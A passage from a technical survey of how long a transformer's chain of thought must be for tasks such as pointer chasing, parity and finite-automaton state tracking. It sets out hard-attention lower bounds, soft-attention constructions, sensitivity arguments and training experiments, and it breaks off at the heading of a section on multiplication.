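The size condition makes the theorem extremely weak in practice. For one layer the exponent is 1/16, so a model with $Hdp = 65{,}536$ falls under the theorem only if the prompt has at least $2^{256}$ tokens, or about $10^{77}$. Each additional layer multiplies the exponent 256 by 16. By contrast, the one-layer theorem of Peng and colleagues applies to a layer of that size once there are a few thousand objects. Chen and colleagues contribute a proof that such limits exist at every fixed depth, without relying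 on any conjecture.

They use it to prove an advantage for traces. A small one-layer transformer can solve the task by writing the $L$ intermediate results, while an $L$-layer decoder without a trace must be far larger. A small $L$-layer decoder therefore needs some trace, but the theorem does not establish how long it must be. Such a decoder can follow roughly one pointer per layer in each pass, so a trace of about $t/L$ tokens should be enough for a chain of $t$ functions of this type. With a fixed number of layers, this is still proportional to the chain's length. The theorem does not rule out a shorter trace, and Sanford and colleagues also left traces for models with more than one layer to future work.

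## Parity

The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the number of 1s is odd and 0 if it is even. A model can find it by writing the parity of the first bit, then of the first two bits, and so on to the end. For the input 1 0 1 1, this running-parity trace is 1, 1, 0, 1, and its last token is the answer. Each token depends only on the token before it and the next input bit.

Amiri and colleagues proved that a transformer with unique hard attention needs a chain of thought of length $\Omega(N)$ to compute the parity of $N$ bits. This bound is tight up to a constant factor, because writing the running parity after each bit takes $O(N)$ tokens. It holds for any fixed number of layers and heads, unlike the exact count for pointer chasing, which holds only for a single layer.

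As with AND, the position a hard-attention head reads can depend on every bit, so the result doesn't follow just from parity depending on every bit and each head reading only one position at a time. Counting look-ups doesn't prove it either, because every input position runs all its own heads before the first trace token appears. By then the model has made $N \cdot H \cdot L$ look-ups, where $H$ is the number of heads per layer and $L$ the number of layers.

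Fixing a single bit to 0 determines the AND of the input, but parity isn't determined until every bit is fixed. Amiri and colleagues use this difference to prove a general theorem. If a transformer with unique hard attention computes a function with a trace that grows more slowly than the input length $N$, then for any fraction $C$ below 1 and all large enough $N$, we can fix the answer by fixing some input symbols and leaving at least $CN$ free. This is impossible for parity, so parity has no such trace. The same argument gives a linear lower bound for any other task whose answer can't be determined by fixing a small fraction of the input.

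### Capturing the attention heads

The proof builds on an idea from *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2019), which fixes a few input bits so that the attention heads attend to almost nothing else.

Suppose a head in the first layer gives position 2 a score of 9 if the bit there is 1, gives position 5 a score of 7 if the bit there is 0, and never gives any other position more than 6. If we fix position 5 to 0, the head will read either position 2 or position 5, whatever the other bits are. In general, we rank the positions by the highest score each could get. Once we fix one of the top $k$ positions to its highest-scoring bit, the head can read only those $k$ positions, because no lower-ranked position can score higher than the fixed one.

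We have to do this for every head at every position while fixing only a small share of the bits. Hahn picks the bits at random and gives them random values. For any one head, the chance that none of its top $k$ candidates gets its highest-scoring value shrinks exponentially as $k$ grows. But the number of heads grows with $N$, so a few failures are likely on a long input. Hahn uses the Lovász local lemma, a theorem from probability theory, to show that all the failures can be avoided at once. The lemma requires each failure to be unlikely and to depend on only a few others, so Hahn first fixes any bits that influence too many heads.

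Each vector in the first layer then depends on a bounded number of input bits. We repeat the argument for each later layer, with the previous layer's vectors in place of the bits. Without a chain of thought, the final answer depends on a bounded number of bits however long the input is, so the transformer cannot compute parity, which depends on every bit.

Amiri and colleagues needed a stronger version because, in every layer, the heads at a trace token can read the vectors at input positions. They showed that for any $C$ below 1 there is a constant $c$, independent of $N$, such that a single restriction can leave at least $CN$ bits free while making every vector at every input position depend on at most $c$ input bits.

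### Fixing the trace token by token

This lemma covers only the input positions. Each trace token adds a new position, whose attention heads could in principle gather information from anywhere. Amiri and colleagues therefore fix a few more input bits for each trace token.

Suppose we have fixed enough bits that the trace so far is the same for every remaining input, and we want to determine the next token too. The model computes it at the position of the latest token, which we know. We take a first-layer head at that position and find the highest score it could give to any position under any setting of the free bits.

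If a trace token gets that score, the head reads that token and we fix no bits. If an input position gets it, the vector there depends on at most $c$ bits, and we set these to the values that produce the score. The head then reads that position, whatever the other free bits are. We do the same for the remaining heads in the layer, and then for each layer above. This fixes at most $c \cdot H \cdot L$ bits and determines the next token.

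After $M$ tokens, counting the answer, at least

$$CN - M \cdot c \cdot H \cdot L$$

bits are still free, and the answer no longer depends on them. If this number is positive, we can flip a free bit. The parity changes and the model's answer does not, so the model is wrong on one of the two inputs. A correct model therefore needs $M \geq CN/(cHL)$, which is linear in $N$.

As an example with invented constants, let $N = 10{,}000$, suppose the lemma leaves 9,000 bits free, and let $c = 5$, $H = 4$ and $L = 2$, so that each token uses up at most 40 free bits. After 224 tokens, at least 40 bits are still free. The contradiction disappears at $9{,}000/40 = 225$ tokens, so the model needs at least that many. The running-parity trace has 10,000 tokens, about 44 times as many, and the theorem does not determine where the true minimum lies between these two numbers.

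### How large the constant is

A value of 5 for $c$ is very generous. In Hahn's lemma, if the vectors in one layer depend on $c$ bits, those in the next may depend on as many as

$$c\,(2^c kH + 1).$$

Even with $k = H = 1$, which is less than the proof allows, this raises $c$ from 1 to 3, then to 27, then to about 3.6 billion. For a three-layer model with that constant, the proof would not rule out an immediate answer on inputs shorter than about 10 billion bits.

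A better proof might lower the constant, but the constant would remain large for deep models, because they can compute the parity of long strings without any chain-of-thought tokens. The method resembles pointer doubling. In the first layer, each position reads the bit before it and stores the parity of that bit and its own. In the second, it reads the position two places back, which gives it the parity of four bits. After $L$ layers with one head each, the last position has the parity of $2^L$ bits, or about a trillion bits with 40 layers. The lower bound describes how the number of tokens must grow as the input gets ever longer at fixed depth, but it gives no minimum for a 40-layer model on 1,000 bits.

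### Training on shortened traces

Amiri and colleagues trained small transformers on random strings of 1 to 500 bits to see how short a trace they could learn. Each model had two layers, two heads per layer and vectors of 256 numbers, and was trained on a single input length and trace length. Some were trained on the full running-parity trace, and others on a version that kept only every $k$-th step, so that each token depended on $k$ new bits. Averaged over three runs, training succeeded up to a $k$ of about 3 across input lengths, which for 500 bits means a trace of roughly 170 tokens. Filler tokens helped much less, even when they outnumbered the input bits.

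The shortest successful trace grew in proportion to the input, as the theorem would suggest, but these models used soft attention because there is no efficient way to train hard attention. The architecture also allows a higher cut-off than 3. A hard-attention transformer of the same shape could take in at least six bits per token, since each of its two second-layer heads can read a position that already stores the parity of three bits. The experiment therefore measured what models learn through training, and it tested only shortened versions of one kind of trace.

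Amiri and colleagues also asked two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1-mini, for the parity of random strings of 10 to 70 bits. The traces that led to correct answers grew at least linearly with the length of the string. DeepSeek-R1 copied out every bit, counted the 1s and then checked whether the count was even. These results are weak evidence that shorter traces don't exist, because the prompt told the models to calculate the parity "manually".

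### Soft attention needs no trace

The theorem does not carry over to soft attention, and majority shows how much the two kinds of attention can differ. Fixing a tenth of the bits does not determine the majority symbol, so the general theorem gives majority a linear lower bound too. But one soft-attention layer can compute majority without any chain of thought by averaging the bits and comparing the average with one half.

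Parity takes a little more work. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, built a two-layer transformer that computes it for strings of any length. A special token at position 0 comes before the input, making $n$ tokens in all. The construction works as follows:

1. A head in the first layer averages over all positions, which gives every position the fraction $k/n$, where $k$ is the number of 1s.
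2. The feed-forward network at position $i$ compares this with $i/n$ and sets a flag if the two are equal. Exactly one position, number $k$, gets a flag.
3. In the second layer, one head gives more weight to odd positions and another gives more to even positions. The difference between their outputs shows whether the flag is at an odd position.

For the input 0 1 1 0 1 the flag goes to position 3, so the parity is odd. Chiang and Cholak implemented the construction and found perfect accuracy on strings of up to 1,000 bits. Its confidence is tiny, however. When $n$ is even, the number that decides the answer is

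$$\pm\frac{2\tanh a}{n^2},$$

where $a$ is a constant that sets how strongly the heads prefer odd or even positions. With $a = 1$ and $n = 1{,}000$, the model gives the right answer a probability of about 0.5000004. Hahn had shown that something like this must happen, because changing one symbol of a long input changes the output of a soft-attention transformer by only $O(1/n)$. Layer normalisation, a standard step that rescales each vector to a fixed spread, can magnify the difference, but real implementations add a small constant that limits how far.

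The construction also gives each position the fraction $i/n$, which isn't available until the model has read the whole text. *A completely uniform transformer for parity* (Kozachinskiy and Steifer, 2025) removes the dependence on $n$ with three layers, but every position must attend to the whole input. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) uses four layers with ordinary soft attention and no layer normalisation. Its position vectors do not depend on the input length and grow only polynomially, and the construction also works in a decoder.

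Kozachinskiy and colleagues also proved that one layer cannot compute parity, however precise its numbers are, if its width stays fixed as the input grows. Their proof uses sensitivity. The argument with Alice and Bob that gave the bounds for pointer chasing doesn't work for parity, because Alice can send the parity of her half in one bit. For the same reason, parity needs no trace in the bandwidth-limited model.

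### Average sensitivity

The sensitivity of a function at a given input is the number of single-bit flips that change the output. The function's average sensitivity is the mean of this number over all strings of $N$ bits.

| Function | Average sensitivity | For $N = 1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| AND | $2N/2^N$ | practically 0 |
| First bit of the string | 1 | 1 |
| Majority | $\Theta(\sqrt{N})$ | about 25 |
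| Parity | $N$ | 1,000 |

Parity has the highest possible sensitivity, because flipping any bit of any string changes it. Flipping one bit changes the majority only when the 0s and 1s are almost balanced, which is true of few strings.

In a one-layer transformer, each head's output is a ratio of two weighted sums of the $N$ input bits. Kozachinskiy and colleagues show that the transformer's answer depends only on the signs of a fixed number of polynomials in the bits, each with a degree that does not grow with $N$. Kane proved in 2014 that the sign of such a polynomial has average sensitivity of at most about $\sqrt{N}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Flipping any bit changes the parity, so parity has average sensitivity $N$ and a one-layer transformer cannot compute it, although it can compute majority.

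### Why training misses the solution

Chiang and Cholak tried to train transformers to compute parity without a trace. They used the same number of layers and heads and the same position vectors as in their own construction, so they knew that a solution existed. Training failed with these settings and many others. When they started from the exact solution and varied the one weight responsible for computing $k/n$, the error oscillated rapidly. This is consistent with the construction, in which miscounting 500 ones by 0.2% moves the flag by one position and reverses the answer. Gradient descent improves the weights by following the local slope of the error, which gives little guidance when the error oscillates this way.

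Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, proved that every transformer that computes parity on long inputs has this problem. Let $T_\theta(x)$ be the output of a transformer with weights $\theta$ on input $x$, with the two answers written as $+1$ and $-1$. They measure how sharp a solution is by changing the weights in a random direction by a small amount $\rho$ and averaging the squared change in the output:

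$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{\|\Delta\|=\rho}\;\big(T_{\theta+\Delta}(x) - T_\theta(x)\big)^2.$$

First the input length $N$ goes to infinity with $\rho$ fixed, and then $\rho$ shrinks to zero. In this limit, the sharpness is at least the average sensitivity divided by $N$, minus a term that shrinks exponentially as the vectors get wider. For parity, this lower bound is close to 1, which is the squared error of a model that always outputs 0 and so gives no information about the answer. For majority, the average sensitivity grows only like $\sqrt{N}$, so the lower bound vanishes because $\sqrt{N}/N$ tends to zero.

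This is because each bit has only a tiny effect. To turn that effect into a definite answer, the model needs either very large weights or a strong boost from layer normalisation, and for parity the necessary size of the weights or boost grows with the input length. A small random change to the weights usually spoils the boost, so correct solutions occupy very little of the space of possible weights. For the same reason, a model that has learned parity almost exactly on short strings will fail on long enough ones.

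Hahn and Rofin tested this on strings of 4 to 30 bits. Some of their models learned parity at these lengths, so the difficulty depends on length. The sharpness of the solutions rose steadily with length for parity but barely changed for majority, where it was also orders of magnitude lower. In 39 successful runs on 25 bits, the error dropped suddenly just as sharpness jumped.

A trace of the running parity removes the problem because each step depends on only two bits, so its sensitivity does not grow with input length. Hahn and Rofin trained a model with this trace and found that sharpness stayed low even at around 300 bits. However, their theorem covers only encoders, and it describes the error landscape at infinite length without proving what gradient descent will do there.

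The sharpness bound also doesn't give a linear lower bound on the length of the trace. Suppose each token adds $\sqrt{N}$ new bits to the running parity, so that the trace has $\sqrt{N}$ tokens, or about 22 for 500 bits. Each step then has a sensitivity of about $\sqrt{N}$, and the bound vanishes as it does for majority. The hard-attention theorem rules out traces this short on long inputs, but for soft attention the only evidence against them here is that training failed beyond a $k$ of about 3. Amiri and colleagues list as an open problem whether, under some other model of the transformer, tasks like parity have sublinear traces that training can find.

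### A guarantee with a trace

A sharp landscape without a trace does not prove that training succeeds with one. Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, supply part of the missing argument. They study an idealised learner that fits the training examples while keeping both the size of the weights and the sharpness low, and they derive upper bounds on its error for new strings. With some constants collected into $A$ and $B$, the bounds are

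$$4N e^{A-B} \;\text{ with the running-parity trace,} \qquad 4 e^{NA-B} \;\text{ without a trace.}$$

$B$ is proportional to the number of training examples, and $A$ reflects how hard it is to learn the parity of two bits. With a trace, the model learns $N$ of these easy steps and their chances of error add up, whereas without a trace the difficulty appears in the exponent.

With invented values of $A = 1$ and $B = 20$, both bounds are small for 10 bits, about 0.0000002 with a trace and 0.0002 without one. For 30 bits, the bound with a trace is still below 0.000001, but the bound without one is about 88,000, which is too large to guarantee anything.

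Three limitations make the comparison less decisive. Without a trace, the upper bound grows rapidly, but the error may not, so the result shows that a guarantee is missing, not that learning fails. $A$ also contains terms that grow with the input length, so the growth with a trace is linear only if we hold them fixed. Finally, Lintilhac and Shaikh assume that the learner finds weights at least as small and flat as those of a transformer they built by hand. They checked this assumption by training small models on combinations of parities, but each parity covered at most five bits because they could not get training to converge for more.

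### Globality degree

Another theory makes a different prediction for parity. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) defines the globality degree of a task as the smallest number of input positions that, together with the count of each symbol in the input, reveal information about the answer. The amount of information may shrink as $N$ grows, but no faster than $1/N^a$ for some constant $a$.

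*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* illustrates globality degree with the task of deciding whether two given nodes are connected in a graph of $2n$ nodes, which forms either one loop or two loops of $n$ nodes each. Any $n-1$ edges look the same in both cases, so the globality degree is at least $n$.

They conjecture that a transformer can efficiently learn to do better than guessing if and only if the globality degree stays constant as the input grows. They have proved only that learning fails for one task with high globality, a variant in which the input has either one loop or three. The proof covers encoders with random initial weights, and it extends to models with a trace of polynomial length if the training data do not show what to write in it. When the data do contain the steps, learnability depends on the globality of each step, which is constant for the running parity. In one experiment,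 a structured trace of this kind let models trained on 30-bit parities handle 50 to 55 bits.

Without a trace, parity has the lowest possible globality, because the symbol counts include the number of 1s, which determines the answer without looking at any individual position. The conjecture therefore predicts that transformers can learn parity efficiently without a trace, as Amiri and colleagues point out, while Hahn and Rofin's theory predicts that learning it will be difficult. Training results so far favour Hahn and Rofin. They don't refute the conjecture, which is about how the resources needed for learning grow with length and requires only slightly better than chance accuracy.

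### Hidden subsets

Several papers with "parity" in their titles or abstracts are about a different problem, in which the answer is the parity of the bits at $k$ secret positions and the learner has to discover those positions. *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a five-bit example with secret positions 1, 2 and 4. For the input 0 1 0 1 0, the bits at those positions are 0, 1 and 1, so the answer is 0. The problem is hard because there are many possible sets of secret positions. With 30 positions, there are 27,405 sets of four and about 155 million sets of fifteen.

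Wen and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer can represent these functions without a chain of thought. They let the width grow with the input, so this doesn't contradict the theorem that one layer cannot compute parity. Learning the secret set is much harder. If the model is too small to store much about past examples, and training goes through the data only a constant number of times, it needs $2^{\Omega(k)}$ examples to do better than chance. In their experiments, more passes over the data made learning easier.

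With a trace, the number of examples needed drops to roughly $N$. The trace in the training data gives the parity of the first secret bit, then of the first two, and so on, which in the example is 0, 1, 0. Each token therefore depends on only one new position, which the model can identify from simple correlations. Without the trace, no single input bit correlates with the answer, so the model can't find the secret positions this way. Kim and Suzuki's *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) also concerns hidden subsets.

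These results count training examples, while Amiri and colleagues count tokens, and their bound holds even for a model built by hand with full knowledge of the task. The results on hidden subsets also don't imply that ordinary parity is hard to learn, because ordinary parity uses every position and the learner has no subset to find. Amiri and colleagues cite work showing that simple feed-forward networks may easily learn the parity of all bits from a suitable random initialization, although the weights have to grow with the input length.

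## Simulating finite automata

The running-parity trace is the record of a machine with two states, even and odd, that changes state whenever it reads a 1. A finite automaton is a machine of this kind with any fixed number of states. It consists of an alphabet, a set of states, a starting state $q_0$ and a transition table $\delta$, which gives the next state for every combination of current state and letter. On a word with letters $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots, \sigma_n$, it goes through the states

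$$q_i = \delta(q_{i-1}, \sigma_i), \qquad i = 1, \dots, n.$$

The task is to find $q_n$, the state after the last letter. In the yes-or-no version, some states count as accepting, and the task is to decide whether $q_n$ is one of them. The words that lead to an accepting state form a regular language. Language model researchers call such problems state tracking, because following a variable's value through a program has the same form.

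### A lamp and a row of objects

Take a lamp with three letters: "on", "off" and "wait", which leaves it as it is.

| Letter | (start) | on | wait | off | on | wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp | off | on | on | off | on | on |

We can find the final state without computing the intermediate ones, because only the last letter other than "wait" matters. A hard-attention head finds that letter in one pass if it scores every "on" or "off" by its position and every "wait" by 0. The words that leave the lamp on also form a language in AC0. One AND gate per position checks that the letter there is "on" and all later letters are "wait", and a single OR gate combines the results.

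The second automaton tracks the order of five objects in a row, which starts as A B C D E. The letter *s* swaps the first two objects, and *r* moves the first object to the end. Sequences of these letters can produce all 120 arrangements, so the automaton has 120 states.

| Letter | (start) | s | r | s | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row | ABCDE | BACDE | ACDEB | CADEB | ADEBC |

The result can depend on every letter and on the order of the letters. Starting from ABCDE, *s r* gives ACDEB, but *r s* gives CBDEA. In the yes-or-no version, the automaton accepts a word if the word returns the row to ABCDE.

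### No trace or a linear one

Amiri and colleagues proved that a transformer with unique hard attention can decide a regular language without a chain of thought if the language is in AC0, and otherwise needs $\Omega(N)$ chain-of-thought tokens on inputs of length $N$. This bound is tight because the transformer can write down the automaton's state after each input symbol, which takes $O(N)$ tokens. The minimum number of tokens for a regular language therefore never grows like $\sqrt{N}$ or $\log N$.

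The first half follows from a 2024 theorem of Yang and colleagues that transformers with hard attention can recognise every regular language in AC0. The second half depends on a 1992 theorem by Barrington and three colleagues. For every regular language outside AC0, there are two words $u$ and $v$ of equal length such that repeating $u$ takes the automaton round a cycle, while $v$ leaves its place in the cycle unchanged.

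For the row of five objects, we can take $u$ = *sssss* and $v$ = *rrrrr*. Five swaps of the first two objects have the same effect as one, and five moves to the end restore the row. A word made of these blocks therefore returns the row to ABCDE exactly when the number of *sssss* blocks is even. A transformer that decides this language can compute parity if each bit is encoded as five letters. The length of its trace must be linear in the number of bits, and so in the number of letters.

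In general, the cycle may have $k$ steps instead of two, and the blocks may need a fixed word before and after them. The answer depends on the number of $u$ blocks modulo $k$. Fixing a small fraction of the letters doesn't determine this count, so the restriction argument that gave the bound for parity applies here too. The lengths of $u$ and $v$ depend only on the automaton, so the translation weakens the bound by a constant factor.

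The two words must be equally long because a circuit or transformer may use the length of the input without extra computation. An automaton that accepts words of even length also alternates between two states, but all words of the same length have the same effect on it. Its language is in AC0 and needs no trace.

Amiri and colleagues also point out that regular languages in AC0 have at most polylogarithmic average sensitivity, while all other regular languages have high average sensitivity. Hahn and Rofin's theory therefore predicts that, without a trace, soft-attention transformers will struggle to learn the same automata that need a trace under hard attention.

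### One token per letter

With hard attention, parity and the row of five objects need equally long traces. With soft attention, parity needs no trace, but the row probably does. Merrill and Sabharwal built a transformer that can simulate any finite automaton with a trace of $n+1$ tokens, namely the starting state and the state after each letter. On *s r s r*, it writes the five rows in the table above and then rejects the word.

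Each new state depends on the previous state, which is the latest token, and on the next letter, which the model has to find. The construction does this in three steps:

1. A start marker comes before the input. At the trace token for $q_{k-1}$, a head averages over the marker and the $k-1$ earlier trace tokens, counting the marker as 1 and the rest as 0. The result is $1/k$. In the same way, the position of letter $j$ computes $1/j$.
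2. Layer normalisation turns each fraction $x$ into a vector of length 1 that points in the direction $(x, 1, -x, -1)$. The product of two such vectors is 1 if the fractions are equal and less than 1 otherwise, so a second head can find letter $k$.
3. The feed-forward network looks up the state and the letter in the transition table and outputs the next state.

The same weights work for words of every length. The proof assumes averaging hard attention, log precision and a slightly modified form of layer normalisation. Soft attention would have trouble with the second step, because neighbouring letters have nearly equal scores. If the target is letter 3, letter 4 scores 0.997 against a maximum of 1, but if the target is letter 1,000, letter 1,001 is only about $5 \times 10^{-13}$ below the maximum.

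Li and colleagues proved a linear upper bound in another way. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that a transformer can evaluate any circuit with $T$ gates in $T$ trace steps, even with a constant number of bits of precision, if its width grows like $\log n$. An automaton reading $n$ letters is a circuit made of $n$ copies of its transition table, so the number of gates is proportional to $n$.

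These constructions do not show that training will find a trace that keeps working on longer words. Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, studied an idealised learner that sees traces up to some length and must continue longer ones. They proved that with a fixed vocabulary, the traces this learner is guaranteed to extend can solve only problems in TC0. If TC0 ≠ NC1, the row of five objects has no such trace. Parity has one that avoids looking up letters by position. The model alternates "even" and "odd" until it has written one more token than there are 1s, so for 1 1 0 1 it writes even, odd, even, odd.

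To handle harder problems, Kraus and colleagues give each position its own signpost token, which the model repeats in the trace, so the vocabulary has to grow with the input. In their experiments, transformers trained from scratch on traces for parity and permutations failed on longer inputs, and signposts helped.

### Barrington's theorem

Tracking the order of five objects through a series of shuffles is hard for a transformer without a chain of thought because composing permutations of five objects is complete for NC1. Barrington showed this by rewriting any NC1 circuit as a long sequence of shuffles, where the input bits determine which shuffles appear. If the circuit outputs 1, the shuffles combine into one that moves all five objects around a single loop, and if it outputs 0, they cancel out.

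The central part is the AND gate. Number the places in the row from 1 to 5. Let $\sigma$ move the objects round the loop 1→2→3→4→5→1 and let $\tau$ move them round 1→3→5→4→2→1. For two bits $x$ and $y$, perform these four steps:

1. If $x = 1$, do $\sigma$.
2. If $y = 1$, do $\tau$.
3. If $x = 1$, undo $\sigma$.
4. If $y = 1$, undo $\tau$.

If $x = 0$, only $\tau$ and its reversal remain, and they cancel, so nothing moves. If $y = 0$, $\sigma$ and its reversal cancel in the same way. If both bits are 1, the four shuffles don't cancel, because their order matters, and they combine into the loop 1→3→2→5→4→1.

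The result is again a loop through all five places, and we can renumber the places to turn it into whichever loop the next gate needs as input. For a NOT gate, we add a fixed shuffle that reverses the loop, so a 1 gives no movement and a 0 gives a loop. We can make OR gates from AND and NOT. Each layer of gates makes the sequence at most four times longer, so a circuit of depth $\log_2 n$ becomes a sequence of at most $4^{\log_2 n} = n^2$ shuffles, which is polynomial in $n$.

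Five is the smallest number of objects for which this works. With four or fewer, nesting the pattern "do one shuffle, do another, undo the first, undo the second" produces fewer and fewer different shuffles, until the only one left moves nothing. Mathematicians call groups with this property solvable.

### Between log n and n

*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) sketches a proof that a log-precision transformer stays within TC0 even with a trace of $O(\log n)$ tokens. If TC0 ≠ NC1, the trace for the row of five objects must therefore grow faster than $\log n$, while $n+1$ tokens suffice. No proof rules out a trace that grows like $(\log n)^2$ or $\sqrt{n}$.

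One way to save tokens is to process several letters at once. *Budget-Constrained Embodied Perception* (2026) analyses this for chains of shuffles that a model processes in blocks of constant length $c$. The model keeps only the combined shuffle, which fits in 7 bits. This takes $n/c$ rounds, which is still linear in $n$. A brief literature search found no published trace for permutation composition that grows more slowly than the length of the word.

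A small saving seems possible if the width can grow with the input. An averaging head can collect a block of letters in one vector by using separate coordinates for each place in the block, and a wide feed-forward network can store a table of the combined effect of every possible block. With a two-letter alphabet and an input of a million letters, blocks of 10 would need a table with 1,024 entries, and the trace would have about 100,000 tokens. If the table grows like $\sqrt{n}$, the trace has about $2n/\log_2 n$ tokens, which is sublinear by only a logarithmic factor.

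### How much current models write

Lee (2026), in *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, measured traces on a version of this task. Each document puts five people in five rooms and then lists swaps, such as "X and Y swapped rooms". The model has to report everyone's final room without running code. Two of the models that solved all five documents with 1,000 swaps used these median numbers of reasoning tokens:

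| Model | 100 swaps | 300 swaps | 1,000 swaps | Tokens per swap at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3,092 | 9,037 | 27,661 | 28 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2,389 | 8,169 | 15,534 | 16 |

Sonnet's traces grew almost in proportion to the number of swaps. Sol's grew more slowly, and less than doubled between 300 and 1,000 swaps. This slower growth isn't evidence of a sublinear method, because 16 tokens per swap leave plenty of room to write the same steps more briefly, and there were only five documents of each length. The linear construction needs about one token per swap, so both models could in principle use far shorter traces without a new algorithm.

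Long traces did not guarantee correct answers. Four of the ten models solved none of the documents with 1,000 swaps. One of them, Nemotron-3-Ultra, reached its limit of 32,768 tokens every time without answering. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) found a similar decline in four frontier models, two of which Lee also tested, but does not report trace lengths. The models did well when assignments only overwrote variables, but fell to chance on swaps and increments when inputs reached 10,000 to 64,000 tokens.

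Lee proposes having the model only list the swaps, while an ordinary program combines them using a table of all $120 \times 120$ products. All seven models tested this way at every length solved every document. The model's output still grows linearly with the number of swaps, but the model can read separate 50-line chunks in parallel. For Sonnet, the median time for 1,000 swaps fell from 136 seconds to 10. Reading the swaps was easy here, since a simple text-matching program also found all of them.

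### Shortcuts with a constant number of layers

Transformers whose attention can average can simulate some automata outside AC0 without a chain of thought. Liu and colleagues, in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022), showed that a constant number of layers is enough whenever all the groups in the automaton are solvable. They call these solutions shortcuts because the model reaches the final state without stepping through the earlier ones.

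The method uses Krohn and Rhodes's 1965 theorem that any finite automaton can be broken into simple parts arranged in series. Each part is a memory cell that can be overwritten (like the lamp), a counter modulo a prime number, or a group that can't be broken down further. Each part receives the input and the states of the parts before it.

Two counters are enough to track the order of three objects in a row. The first tracks whether the number of swaps so far is odd, which determines whether each rotation counts as a step forwards or backwards. The second then only has to add up the steps modulo 3. This method fails with five objects because the even shuffles form a group that can't be broken down into smaller groups.

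Liu and colleagues' construction uses different weights for each input length. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* uses the same weights for all lengths, for transformers with averaging hard attention and log precision. A memory cell takes one layer and a counter takes eight, so a row of three objects needs 16 layers regardless of input length. If TC0 ≠ NC1, automata built from memory cells and counters are the only ones that such a transformer can simulate without a trace.

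| Automaton | Trace with unique hard attention | Trace with averaging hard attention and log precision |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp | none | none |
| Parity, or a row of three objects | $\Theta(n)$ | none |
| Row of five objects | $\Theta(n)$ | at most $n+1$; more than $O(\log n)$ if TC0 ≠ NC1 |

Trained transformers often fail to learn shortcuts that work on longer inputs, and the existence of a shortcut doesn't predict when they will succeed. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) compares two very similar regular languages, one with words built from *ab* and *bbaa* and the other with words built from *ab* and *aabb*. Transformers generalise to longer words far better on one than on the other.

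### More layers

If the number of layers can grow, a transformer can handle the row of five objects without chain-of-thought tokens by repeatedly combining neighbours in pairs, as an NC1 circuit does. Liu and colleagues gave a construction with $O(\log n)$ layers, but it needs separate weights for each input length, special position vectors and a network without residual connections (which add each layer's input to its output). Brösamle and Eckstein note that its soft-attention version also needs attention weights that grow like $n \log n$.

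In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal avoid these conditions, though they still assume averaging hard attention and a modified layer normalisation. Their transformer repeats one block of eight layers $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ times and then applies nine more, which makes 89 layers for 1,000 letters. If the layers can differ from one another, the number falls to

$$4\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 5.$$

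With 32 layers, this covers words of up to 64 letters, and with 80 layers, up to 262,144. Real models have a fixed number of layers, so they may need a chain-of-thought trace for longer words.

Merrill and Sabharwal tested the prediction by training transformers to compose even shuffles of five objects. They recorded the longest prefix on which each model was at least 95% accurate. Doubling this length took about 4.8 more layers, close to the 4 in the formula. Their fitted line gives roughly 310 letters for a 24-layer model. Extra width helped much less, since doubling the width of a six-layer model added only about seven letters.

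### Recurrent layers

A recurrent layer keeps a state and updates it after every token, so it can simulate an automaton while reading the input. For parity, the state can be a single number. The layer starts with 1 and multiplies it by −1 for every 1 in the input and by 1 for every 0. On the input 1 0 1 1, the state becomes −1, −1, 1, −1, and the final −1 means the number of 1s is odd.

Many fast recurrent layers allow only multipliers between 0 and 1, which cannot change the sign of the state. In larger states, a matrix replaces the multiplier, and its eigenvalues, the factors by which it scales certain directions, play the same role. Grazzi and colleagues proved in 2024 that linear recurrent networks without negative eigenvalues cannot compute parity, and that allowing negative ones removes this limitation. The impossibility result assumes exact arithmetic, but *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy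 and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* describes a recurrent layer with non-negative eigenvalues that can alternate between two states because of rounding.

That layer is a Gated DeltaNet, a type that some recent language models combine with attention. Leaving out a factor that lets it forget, it multiplies its state by

$$I - \beta k k^{\top},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, $k$ is a vector of length 1 and $\beta$ is a number, both computed from the current token. The eigenvalues are 1 and $1-\beta$, so negative ones require $\beta$ above 1. With $\beta = 2$ and $k = (1,-1,0,0,0)/\sqrt{2}$, the matrix swaps the first two coordinates, which is exactly the letter *s*. With negative eigenvalues and a fixed string of tokens placed before the input, Gated DeltaNets can simulate every finite automaton without a trace, even at fixed precision.

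The benchmark paper also trained models with 275 million parameters on sequences of 8 to 256 assignments and tested them on sequences of up to 64,000. On swaps, transformers did not fully learn the task even at the training lengths. Gated DeltaNets learned it at those lengths, and those with negative eigenvalues stayed accurate up to about ten times the training length. On increments, which require counting, Gated DeltaNets generalised perfectly with or without negative eigenvalues.

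## Multiplication, median and graph reachability under hard attention

Amiri and colleagues also applied their general theorem to multiplication, finding a median and finding a path through a graph. By that theorem, a transformer with unique hard attention needs a chain of thought whose length grows linearly with the input whenever fixing a small fraction of the input symbols can't determine the answer. To prove each lower bound, we therefore only need to work out how many symbols must be fixed to determine the answer, which is a property of the task alone.

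### The middle digit of a product

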